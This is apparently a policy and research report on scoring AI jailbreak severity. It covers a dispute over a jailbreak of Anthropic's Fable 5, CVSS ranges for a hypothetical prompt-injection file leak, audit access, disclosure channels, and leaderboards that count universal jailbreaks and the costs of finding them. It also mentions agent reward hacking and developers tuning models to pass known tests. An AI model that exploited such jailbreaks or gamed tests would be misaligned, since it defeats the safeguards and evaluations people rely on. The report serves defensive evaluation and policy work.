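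In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Stamos described Mythos as exceptional at searching a huge program for hours and then writing complete working attacks. He said that Amazon didn't claim to have got Fable 5 to do that. This counts against Sacks's account, though Amazon's researchers may not have tried.

Officials published no evidence that the technique went further. The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of the outputs in the report, but the company's claim about the technique as a whole rests largely on its own statements.

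The two sides may have been judging different evidence. Axios reported that at least five other companies had called senior officials. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a different jailbreak of Fable 5, and on 9 June one of its researchers, Xander Davies, wrote that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some observers first assumed the institute's jailbreak had prompted the export controls. Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak is compatible with Davies's, but officials who considered the institute's findings alongside Amazon's report would have had more reason to worry than if they had considered Amazon's report alone.

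### Both accounts on the July scale

The scale that Anthropic published in July gives very different results depending on whose account is right. The table applies it to each side's version of the facts:

| Axis | If Anthropic is right | If Sacks is right |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because other models do the same | Up to 4, for expert-level help that only Mythos could match |
| Breadth | Not scored | High, if the bypass unlocks most of Mythos's abilities |
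| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Depends on how much skill and how many attempts it takes |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 0 if Amazon kept it confidential, higher if others had found it |
| Level | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0, possibly CJS-4 |

Almost everything depends on capability gain, since a 0 ends the scoring and even a 1 would bring in all the other marks.

The discoverability mark could depend on whether a China-linked group had also found the jailbreak. Semafor reported that officials suspected such a group, but summaries of its report differ on what they suspected it of doing. According to Financial Express, officials thought the group might have used the same jailbreak, while Tom's Hardware says they thought it had gained access to Mythos. Only the first claim, if true, would show that other people had found the technique. Officials gave no public evidence for either claim, and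 Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak.

With a shared scale, each side would have had to give a score for capability gain. Officials would have had to name something that Fable 5 did and no available tool could do, and Anthropic would have had to show its comparison tests. A third party could then have checked the capability gain by running the same tasks on other models and trying the technique on harder tasks. But the scale only defines how to score capability gain, so without those tests one side could have kept scoring it 0 and the other 4.

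The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was well placed to run such tests. Anthropic says that CAISI examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That judgement is about the safeguards as a whole, and safeguards that are strong overall can still have one serious flaw.

Even if the official and Stamos had given the jailbreak the same CJS level, they could still have disagreed about whether to withdraw the model. The administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government, because the country's defences had to be ready for it. On that view, the underlying model's abilities matter more than the severity of any particular jailbreak. Stamos thinks the government should act only against the ability to create complete working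 exploits.

The end of the dispute didn't show who had been right about the severity either. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Lutnick withdrew the controls after his department evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means that a technology reaches people who aren't supposed to have it. Officials may have lifted the controls because Anthropic had fixed a serious flaw, or because the fix gave them a way to back down over a minor one. In mid-June, Stamos had advised them to back down this way, by calling Anthropic's changes a victory and removing the restrictions.

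### The developer as author of the scale

Anthropic outlined the four axes on 30 June, the day the controls ended. Any vendor has an interest in how its products' flaws are scored, but Anthropic was writing the rules just after losing its main new product for 18 days. Under the draft's rule on zero capability gain, the argument Anthropic had used against the government in June is enough for a score of CJS-0.

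The rule may still be right. Amazon, whose researchers found the jailbreak, is helping to develop the scale, and Anthropic says the government has given feedback on it. Herrera and Nolan also mention a Politico report from 18 June that the government and Anthropic were planning a joint framework for judging jailbreaks. Outsiders without Anthropic's stake in the result have also proposed giving little weight to abilities that attackers already have. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, did so four days before Anthropic published its outline.

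### Proposals for the next incident

The Commerce Department imposed the controls without a formal interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recommends a standing process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA). They would meet AI companies every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. When someone reported a jailbreak, the agencies would reproduce it, try variants of it and test it on models from across the industry. They would then assess its severity, share the result within the government and decide what they could safely tell the public.

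CNAS would judge severity on four axes:

- Universality is how many kinds of forbidden request the jailbreak works on.
- Depth is whether it works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out as an agent.
- Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, with low marks for abilities that are already available.
- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

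Three of these resemble axes on Anthropic's scale, but depth is new. It would have been useful in the Fable 5 case because it separates help with individual flaws from the long autonomous attacks that Stamos considers the real concern. CNAS also has no rule that ends scoring early, so a jailbreak with a low score for unlocks would still be scored on the rest.

The testing would probably have helped more than the axes. CAISI and the NSA could have tried variants of Amazon's technique to check whether it went further than Amazon's report showed, and tested other models to check Anthropic's comparison. The public still has to take both points largely on trust.

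CNAS wants the response to a jailbreak to match its severity. The mildest option is to patch the jailbreak. Stronger options are to correct the safeguards more broadly, limit access to people with a verified identity, or cut off public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. But CNAS doesn't say what score would justify each step, so officials could agree that a jailbreak was moderately severe and still disagree about whether to shut the model down.

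The government has reason to distrust a low score from an AI company, but the proposed assessors aren't neutral either. CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan describe, the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A process run by these two agencies would give officials better evidence than they had in June, but a company would have reason to distrust a high score from them.

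Stamos and Anthropic both want written rules that apply to every developer. Stamos compared the case with aviation, where, if the regulator grounds an aircraft, the manufacturer knows why and what it has to fix. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a transparent process set out in law. It also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards so that they could run their own tests before release.

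## Scoring with missing facts and with added access

A scorer who doesn't know the value of a CVSS metric can calculate the score for every combination of values that fits the evidence and report the lowest and highest scores. This takes longer than guessing one combination, but it shows readers how precisely the evidence determines the score.

### Calculating the range

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt injection that gets a hosted AI assistant to leak confidential files. Tests establish five of the eight answers for version 3.1: the attack works over a network (AV:N), is simple (AC:L), needs no help from the victim (UI:N), seriously exposes confidential data (C:H) and doesn't take the service down (A:N). But the researcher ran every test from an ordinary account and doesn't know whether someone without an account could do the same. The tests also don't show whether the damage crosses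 a security boundary or whether an attacker could alter data.

That leaves two possible answers for Privileges Required, two for Scope and three for Integrity, which makes 12 vectors:

| | Integrity None | Integrity Low | Integrity High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope Unchanged, privileges Low | 6.5 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Scope Unchanged, privileges None | 7.5 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Scope Changed, privileges Low | 7.7 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
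| Scope Changed, privileges None | 8.6 | 9.3 | 10.0 |

The score could range from 6.5 (Medium) to 10.0 (Critical). The table includes both Microsoft's score for the Copilot flaw (9.3) and NVD's (7.5), so this researcher's evidence would fit either.

The scoring rules from earlier sections give scores at opposite ends of this range. FIRST tells scorers to count only damage they are confident an attacker can do, which gives 6.5 or 7.5 here. NVD's practice of assuming the worst when details are missing gives 10.0. Using the midpoint, 8.25, is no better, because none of the 12 vectors has that score.

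A researcher could report the result like this:

```
Score:    6.5 to 10.0 (Medium to Critical), CVSS v3.1
Known:    AV:N, AC:L, UI:N, C:H, A:N
Unknown:  PR (None or Low), S (either), I (any)
Access:   queries from one ordinary account
```

The same method works for version 4.0, but its three questions about damage to other systems have three possible answers each. If the researcher couldn't answer any of them, there would be 162 vectors to check instead of 12, all of which a short program can score.

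### The fact that narrows the range most

The researcher may be able to get only one more fact from the vendor. The next table shows what each of the three would do to the range:

| Fact learned | Possible ranges afterwards | Widest range left |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | None: 6.5–8.6, Low: 7.1–9.3, High: 8.1–10.0 | 2.2 points |
| Scope | Unchanged: 6.5–9.1, Changed: 7.7–10.0 | 2.6 points |
| Privileges Required | Low: 6.5–9.6, None: 7.5–10.0 | 3.1 points |

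Learning the Integrity value would narrow the range of possible scores most, whichever value is correct. The best question for the vendor is therefore what the assistant can write to. If it can't write to anything, the flaw can't be Critical. Knowing Scope or Privileges Required wouldn't rule out a Critical score.

The researcher can also do more tests, but successful attacks only raise the bottom of the range. If a message from a stranger triggers the leak and the researcher can get the assistant to edit a test file, the bottom rises from 6.5 to 8.2 while the top stays at 10.0. To lower the top, someone has to show that an attacker can't do something, and a few failed attempts don't show that. An outsider depends on the vendor most for this, and a list of the assistant's tools and permissions would be better evidence than a simple assurance.

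### Putting flaws in order

With ranges, one flaw is definitely more severe than another on the CVSS scale only if its lowest possible score is above the other's highest. Suppose the leak is one of three flaws in different products:

- The leak scores 6.5 to 10.0.
- A flaw whose vendor has disclosed every relevant fact scores 8.2.
- A flaw that exposes a little data, and only through a difficult attack that needs an account and a victim's help, scores 2.6 or 3.0, depending on Scope.

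The last flaw ranks below the other two. The leak and the fully disclosed flaw can't be put in strict order on this evidence, because the disclosed flaw's score of 8.2 falls inside the leak's range. The result is a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs can't be ordered. A security team could reasonably work on the leak first because it might be a 10.0. That would be a decision about how much risk to accept while waiting for facts, and the team shouldn't record it as a finding that the leak is more severe.

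Two flaws with overlapping score ranges can still be ranked in some cases where they share the same missing fact. Suppose two flaws in one assistant let strangers read the same confidential files, and the second also lets them alter some data there. If Scope is the only unknown, the first flaw scores 7.5 or 8.6 and the second 8.2 or 9.3. These ranges overlap, but if both attacks cross the same boundary or neither does, the second flaw scores 0.7 higher and ranks first. Scorers should compare flaws under each possible set of facts before calling them tied.

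Scorers could go further and give each unknown answer a probability. For example, they might give an 80% chance that the leak needs no account and a 50% chance that Scope is Changed, and put Integrity at 50% None, 30% Low and 20% High. If the three are independent, the chance that the leak is Critical is 30%. That chance rises to 38% if the probability that Scope is Changed is 80%, and it falls to 22% if that probability is 20%.

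Probabilities would let a team rank flaws whose ranges overlap, but the scorer needs some basis for them. Four of the 12 vectors are Critical, but that doesn't make the chance of a Critical score one in three, because the 12 needn't be equally likely. The metrics are probably not independent either, since an assistant that can write to a company's file service is more likely to have both a High for Integrity and a Changed Scope. A range doesn't require these guesses, so it seems the better choice for a published score, though a team could still use probabilities to plan its own work.

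### Report Confidence

The Report Confidence metric in CVSS version 3.1 measures confidence that a vulnerability exists and that its known technical details are credible, according to CERT/CC's *Report Confidence*. Scorers can choose Unknown, Reasonable or Confirmed. They can choose Confirmed if detailed reports exist, someone can reproduce the vulnerability, source code is available to check the claims, or the vendor has confirmed the vulnerability.

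In FIRST's specification, setting the metric to Unknown multiplies the score by 0.92, which would lower NVD's score for the Copilot flaw from 7.5 (High) to 6.9 (Medium). Setting it to Confirmed or leaving it blank doesn't change the score.

A multiplier can't replace a range. Applying Unknown to the leak would turn 6.5–10.0 into 6.0–9.2, which is lower but nearly as wide. Lowering the score makes sense if the doubt is about whether the flaw exists, since a nonexistent flaw does no damage. It makes less sense if everyone agrees that the flaw exists and the doubt is about how far the damage goes, because the true score could just as easily be higher.

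Microsoft had confirmed the Copilot flaw, so there was no doubt to record under Report Confidence, but Microsoft and NVD still disagreed about two of the eight answers. Report Confidence also changes only the temporal and environmental scores, as the equations published by NVD show, so someone who reads only base scores never sees its effect.

Version 4.0 dropped the metric and another for whether a fix is available, as Qualys' *Understanding CVSS v4 and everything you need to know* (2023) explains. According to Finite State's *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity*, the two were almost always set to the same values. If so, little was lost in practice, but scorers can no longer mark a report as doubtful within the score, even crudely. FIRST's version 4.0 calculation assumes the most severe value for any threat or environmental answer left blank.

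When a scoring system has no answer for "unknown", an uncertain answer can look like an established fact. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Trend Micro, Inc. as of 09/05/2025* (2025) compares scores from Trend Micro, a security software company, with those from NVD's analysts. For CVE-2022-28339, they agreed on seven answers, but Trend Micro chose Low for Privileges Required and NVD chose None. The reason given is "No privileges needed by attacker identified by NVD analyst". That could mean the analyst established that an attacker needs no account, or only that the public information didn't mention one. In the second case, "None or Low" would have been more accurate.

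### What each level of access settles

Scorers can narrow a range much faster if the developer or deployer gives them access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds. With black-box access, auditors can only send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind the model's choice of words. White-box access covers the model's weights and internal activity, and lets auditors fine-tune the model (train it further). Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as source code, training data and internal test results.

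Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone aren't enough for a rigorous audit. Queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, because there are far too many possible inputs to test. They also don't let auditors test an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. And a developer who knows which tests the auditors use can change the model's behaviour on those tests without fixing the underlying fault. When someone retests a jailbreak after a reported fix, a refusal may therefore mean that the developer has corrected the weakness or only that it has blocked one prompt.

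The paper is about audits in general. For severity scoring, what matters is which answers each kind of access settles:

| Access | What it can settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Attack Vector, often User Interaction, and a minimum for each kind of damage | Scope, the most damage possible, the top grades for capability gain |
| Logs and system documentation | Scope, Privileges Required, what the assistant can read and alter, earlier use of the flaw | Capability gain, other companies' deployments |
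| Unsafeguarded model | How much of the model's ability a jailbreak unlocks | Scope, Privileges Required, connected tools and data |
| Weights and training records | Hidden abilities, memorised data, poisoned training | Privileges Required, connected tools and data |

#### Logs and system documentation

For scoring the leak, the most useful access is probably to the deployer's documentation. Suppose it shows that the assistant reads mail from anyone, can't write to anything and fetches files from a service with its own permissions. Privileges Required is then None, Integrity is None and Scope is Changed, so the researcher can narrow the range of 6.5–10.0 to a single score of 8.6 without access to the model's weights.

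Logs can help check whether documentation is out of date. If they show that the assistant edited a file last week, a documented claim that it can't write to files is wrong. Logs can also show whether other accounts have used the same attack, which is relevant to the discoverability marks in the jailbreak scales. But logs contain customers' private conversations, so the deployer has a legitimate reason not to hand them over. It might be enough for the deployer to search the logs while the researcher watches.

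#### The unsafeguarded model

Access to the unsafeguarded model helps little with a CVSS score but a great deal with scoring capability gain, because the scorer can find the upper limit of that gain, which can't be found by querying the safeguarded model.

Testers have to specify which safeguards are off, because a developer can switch off separate filters and leave in place the refusals that the model learned in training. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks when jailbroken, 40 with only its filters off, and 70 with its refusals removed too. The jailbreak then unlocks as much as switching off the filters does, but much less than removing both safeguards. On the Frontier Model Forum's framework, only the first comparison would seem to support the top grade.

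#### Weights and training records

According to Casper and colleagues, developers try to remove harmful abilities through fine-tuning, but those abilities can resurface after further fine-tuning on a small number of new examples. Auditors who can fine-tune a model can therefore look for abilities that ordinary tests miss. They can also study the model's internal activity for signs of particular knowledge, though Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect.

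When an assistant reveals personal data, whether it memorised the data or looked it up can determine if the flaw is Moderate or Critical on Red Hat's severity scale. Auditors with access to the training data can search it for the leaked text to help find out which happened. If the text isn't there, the assistant probably looked it up.

Even complete access to the weights would leave the leak's score at 6.5–10.0, because the weights don't show which tools a law firm has connected or which accounts can send its assistant mail. Casper and colleagues similarly list the study of source code and data only under outside-the-box access. More access to the model can't replace information about the product, so a scorer should work out which answers are missing before asking for access.

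#### The case for queries

A later paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), defends black-box access as the minimum that auditors need. Querying a system produces concrete evidence about how that particular system would behave in practice, and it carries less risk than stronger forms of access. The paper doesn't claim that queries are always enough, and it raises the question of when auditors need more.

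The two papers are easy to reconcile on severity. A score describes a flaw in a deployed product, so someone has to attack that product with its safeguards on. Results from an unsafeguarded model can't replace this test, because they don't show what a real attacker would get. Queries can establish that an attack works and the minimum damage it does, and the other forms of access help show how much worse it could be.

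Developers worry that auditors might leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or having them work on site. They compare this with nuclear safeguards, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. The paper shows that the techniques exist and argues well for their value. But it draws mostly on other people's experiments and doesn't compare audits of the same system at different levels of access, so it can't show how many more flaws each level would reveal.

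It also recommends that auditors disclose their access and methods, because readers need both to interpret the results. Severity scores need the same disclosure, since "6.5–10.0 from queries" and "8.6 after reading the system documentation" are both accurate reports of the same leak.

Access doesn't settle who decides the grade, either. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the experience of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says that developers listen but dispute the severity of findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

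### How findings reach developers

A scorer without a testing agreement has to find some other way to reach the developer. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies from the market-research firm Gartner's lists of AI products and found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%). Another 40% paid for valid reports, and the rest accepted reports without paying or gave only an email address.

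Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities or AI products in their policies. Model providers did better than average; 48% mentioned AI and 8% had no channel. Among providers of data science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel, though the researchers note that many of these products are harder for attackers to reach.

A channel is of little use if the flaw is out of scope. When Piao and colleagues looked at how policies treat particular problems, they found large differences:

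| Type of flaw | Share of policies treating it as in scope |
|---|---|
| Extracting a model | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful or unsafe output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 17% |

Vendors are therefore more likely to consider a report that an assistant leaked files than a report that it wrote something dangerous. CVSS has the same bias, since it scores many jailbreaks at 0.0. Yet most of the real incidents that Piao and colleagues examined involved unsafe content. That doesn't prove that unsafe content does the most harm, because the incidents came from a public database that relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, who may notice offensive output more readily than a quiet data leak. But a ranking based on flaws vendors have accepted and scored would omit many of the problems people report.

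Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and both require researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The developer grades each report against a rubric that the researcher can't see, and the researcher can't publish the finding without permission. Another researcher therefore can't score the same jailbreak independently, so there is no way to check whether scorers agree.

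Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't require an NDA. Researchers may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, but they don't get paid.

Google told researchers that disclosure programmes aren't the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) that worked across many kinds of harmful request, and he included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

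Both authors have a stake in better treatment for outside researchers, and they give no data for their claim that one developer's top-severity jailbreak might hardly interest another. But their remedies would make such data possible. They want developers to publish their rubrics in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and the published statistics would include each case. If one developer overruled the experts far more often than others, outsiders would have some evidence that it was grading too low.

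### FLARE-AI

Researchers who find a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may have to fill in a different form for each company. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that the number of required answers ranged from four on OpenAI's security form to as many as 20 on CISA's. Most systems asked for the model's name, but few asked for details that developers say they need to reproduce a flaw, such as the model's version and how the reporter had accessed it.

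FLARE-AI is the group's free, open-source alternative. The researchers consulted 49 experts while designing it, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CISA. The first questions on the form are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, since even possessing such material can be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions come next. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required.

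The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several developers, vulnerability databases and coordinating bodies at once. That should help with jailbreaks that affect many models, because Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

Several features help scorers who don't have all the facts. During the consultation, security researchers asked for "unknown" as an answer to questions that require specialist knowledge, and the designers added it. Academics pointed out that reporters often can't know whether training data or hidden instructions caused a flaw in a closed system. The form also has an optional field for a session identifier, which lets the developer find the conversation in its logs. The developer can then check which filters were active and what the assistant did, without showing the researcher anyone else's data.

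FLARE-AI also separates severity for an individual from severity for society. An assistant that flatters its users may do little harm to any one person but a lot of harm across millions of conversations. CVSS has no equivalent distinction. An outsider would struggle to rate severity for society without knowing how many people use the product.

The weak point is the conversion to CVSS. FLARE-AI can use the reporter's severity rating to fill in CVSS metrics when sending a report into the CVE system. But CVSS has no "unknown" option for its base metrics, so the conversion turns an uncertain report into a definite vector. The researcher with the leak might correctly mark three answers as unknown, and the recipient would still see an exact score. Sending the range and the original answers would avoid this.

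Longpre and colleagues have had security researchers try early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting flaws the researchers had already found, but haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster decisions. Several organisations have committed to receiving its reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part.

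## Ranking whole deployed models from outside tests

Outside testers can also compare whole models without going through the reporting system. They run the same attacks on several products and count how often each product gives a harmful answer. The count covers both the model and the filters around it, so testers don't need to know which layer stopped an attack.

### The same attacks on four models

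*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that FAR.AI ran on four leading models in June and July 2026. The researchers built 1,500 attacks by combining mostly public jailbreak techniques. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester designed the other 500. The 360 requests covered five domains, with 72 in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

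An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if the model gave real help with at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain. This is narrower than the usual meaning, since an attack could qualify by working only on cyber requests.

Running every attack with every request on all four models would have taken more than two million attempts. The researchers instead tested in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

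1. They tried each attack on eight requests and kept it if it worked on at least four.
2. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests and applied the 75% threshold.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
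| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Chance probably doesn't explain the difference between Grok and Gemini. The 95% confidence interval for random attacks is about 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are tied, so the ranking is a partial order with three levels.

Because of the threshold, an attack that works on 70% of the requests in a domain counts the same as one that never works, though it might be enough for an attacker who needs a single answer. Without a jailbreak, Grok complied with 15 of the 360 requests in at least one of ten tries, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Fable 5 with none. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), claims that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". That is true of universal jailbreaks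 but not of every answer, unless the software misjudged GPT-5.6 Sol's one compliant answer.

### What zero findings show

Finding no universal jailbreaks doesn't prove that none exist, but it does limit how common they can be. If a share *p* of random attacks worked, the chance that 1,000 independent attacks would all fail is (1 − *p*)^1000. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

```
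(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05
p            = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.003, or 0.3%
```

This calculation still works when attacks are tested in stages, because each attack either passes all three stages and counts as a yes, or fails one and counts as a no. The bound therefore applies to the share of attacks that would pass all three stages, which is slightly smaller than the share that are universal. An attack that works on exactly 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage and a 99.8% chance of passing the second, assuming the requests are a random sample. Allowing for universal attacks that fail a stage by chance raises the bound only from 0.30% to about 0.31%.

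The automated judge is a bigger problem. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 answers and found that the judge missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed ones. If those rates held for every attack, an attack that worked on 75% of requests would appear to work on about 58% and wouldn't count. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the threshold. The zeros may therefore rule out common attacks that work nearly every time, but not those that work three times in four.

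The researchers argue that these errors don't affect the comparison between models, because the judge missed similar shares for Gemini and Grok. But they couldn't measure the miss rate for the stronger models, because their review of 200 random answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two earlier models, found no successful jailbreaks that the judge could have missed.

The random attacks also weren't fully independent. The researchers spread them evenly over 23 basic types, which doesn't weaken the bound on the average success rate. But every attack faced the same eight requests per domain in the first stage, so if a model happened to guard those requests unusually well, many attacks would have failed together. Strictly, the 0.3% figure applies only to attacks drawn in the same way and tried on the same requests.

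The techniques can produce more than 100 million combinations, so if each were equally likely to come up, a bound of 0.3% would still allow for 300,000 working attacks. The 500 expert-built attacks don't support a similar bound, because one person chose them by hand and the population they represent is unknown.

Both sets also leave out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI made clear in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that he didn't intend this to be the hardest possible test. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested, taking between ten minutes and several hours. The institute's progress in June towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 is consistent with FAR.AI's result of zero, since a skilled team that learns from each refusal can find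 attacks that random search misses.

### What a jailbreak costs to find

FAR.AI also estimated how much an attacker with its toolkit would spend on API fees to find one universal jailbreak by random search. The amounts depend heavily on the method:

| Method | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's spending divided by jailbreaks found | $58 | $278 | No figure, since none were found |
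| Attacker who screens attacks cheaply, median of five domains | $164 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Attacker who tests every attack in full, median of five domains | $925 | $3,300 | Over $14,200 |

The attacker who screens first tries each attack on eight requests, then runs the full test of 103 requests only if the attack works on at least four. For models with no observed jailbreaks, the calculation assumes that about three attacks in the pool could have worked, by the same statistical reasoning as the 0.3% bound.

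FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a gap of more than a hundredfold between $58 and $14,000, but the two figures come from different calculations. The $14,200 minimum is the same whether or not the attacker screens first, although screening makes Gemini about eight times cheaper to break, so the minimum seems to be based on an attacker who tests nearly every attack in full. If all the costs are calculated that way, the gap is at least 15-fold for Grok and at least fourfold for Gemini. The real gap could be far larger, because nobody knows what a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost, or whether this kind of search would find one.

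All three methods rank Grok below Gemini and Gemini below the other two. Timm and colleagues also varied the assumptions behind their cost model, and the order stayed the same each time. The order of domains is less stable. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Grok's weakest domain is cyber, at $24, when spending is divided by the number of jailbreaks. With the attacker who screens, cyber costs $206 and the weakest domain is chemical threats, at $102. One possible reason is that the second method discounts near-duplicate attacks.

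In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models, so a buyer who cared only about biological misuse would see them as tied on this part of the test, even though their overall counts differ greatly.

### Whether counting jailbreaks measures safety

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected to reading the results as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini. He told WIRED that jailbreaks differ in severity, so a count of them doesn't show how safe a model is overall.

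He is right about the count. Suppose 200 jailbreaks of one model produce instructions that don't work, while a single jailbreak of another produces expert help with a weapon. A ranking by count would rate the first model as far less safe, although the second is more dangerous. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or gave an attacker a real advantage. Many of the 448 jailbreaks found on Grok and the 249 on Gemini are also variations on the same few ideas, so the totals overstate the number of separate weaknesses.

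The researchers reply that jailbreaks no longer reduce the abilities of the most capable models much, and that the difference in counts is too large for any such reduction to reverse the comparison. The first point addresses only part of the objection, because models also differ in ability before they are jailbroken. If Gemini were much more capable than Grok in chemistry, its 18 random jailbreaks could matter more than Grok's 63.

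FAR.AI's better reply is that it was testing for a minimum standard under equal conditions. According to the press release, meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure, but failing it means that publicly documented techniques, which other developers already block, can break the model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". By that standard, one reliable jailbreak is enough for a model to fail, and the developer can't excuse it by pointing to a worse one.

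This answers Shah's objection to the pass-or-fail result but not to the numerical ranking. The tests support the claim that Gemini 3.1 Pro lacked some protection that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had. Random search found 3.5 times as many jailbreaks in Grok as in Gemini, but that doesn't show that Grok was 3.5 times as dangerous.

The test conditions were nearly the same for all four models. FAR.AI tested Gemini about two weeks before the other three and allowed it shorter answers, but the limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of them. In the first stage, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium level of reasoning, while Gemini and Grok ran at a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this should have slightly disadvantaged the two winners, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

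Earlier testing could also create a less visible difference between models. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists FAR.AI among the outside testers that developers have used before release. A developer that had already worked with FAR.AI might have fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI's testers tend to look for. Those fixes would be real improvements, but they could help the model more on FAR.AI's leaderboard than against attackers who use other methods.

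### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, covers far more models and hazards, with 17 benchmarks and results for 78 models. It scores 54 of them on resisting jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. The score is the chance that one attempt succeeds, so the tracker can separate models that would tie at zero under FAR.AI's 75% threshold. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they don't end up in training data.

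It also measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, known as reward hacking, in 25 scenarios. Three models released or reported on in November have scores on all three of these benchmarks (lower is better):

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

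Readers have to check how many attempts each percentage allows. iAfrica, drawing on a report by TechCrunch, gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon a score of 2.3% for prompt injection, but that is the chance of at least one success within 15 attacks. Astra's 2.9% for biological misuse is the chance within one attempt. If attempts were independent, 2.9% each would add up to about 36% over 15 attempts:

```
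1 − (1 − 0.029)^15 = 0.36
```

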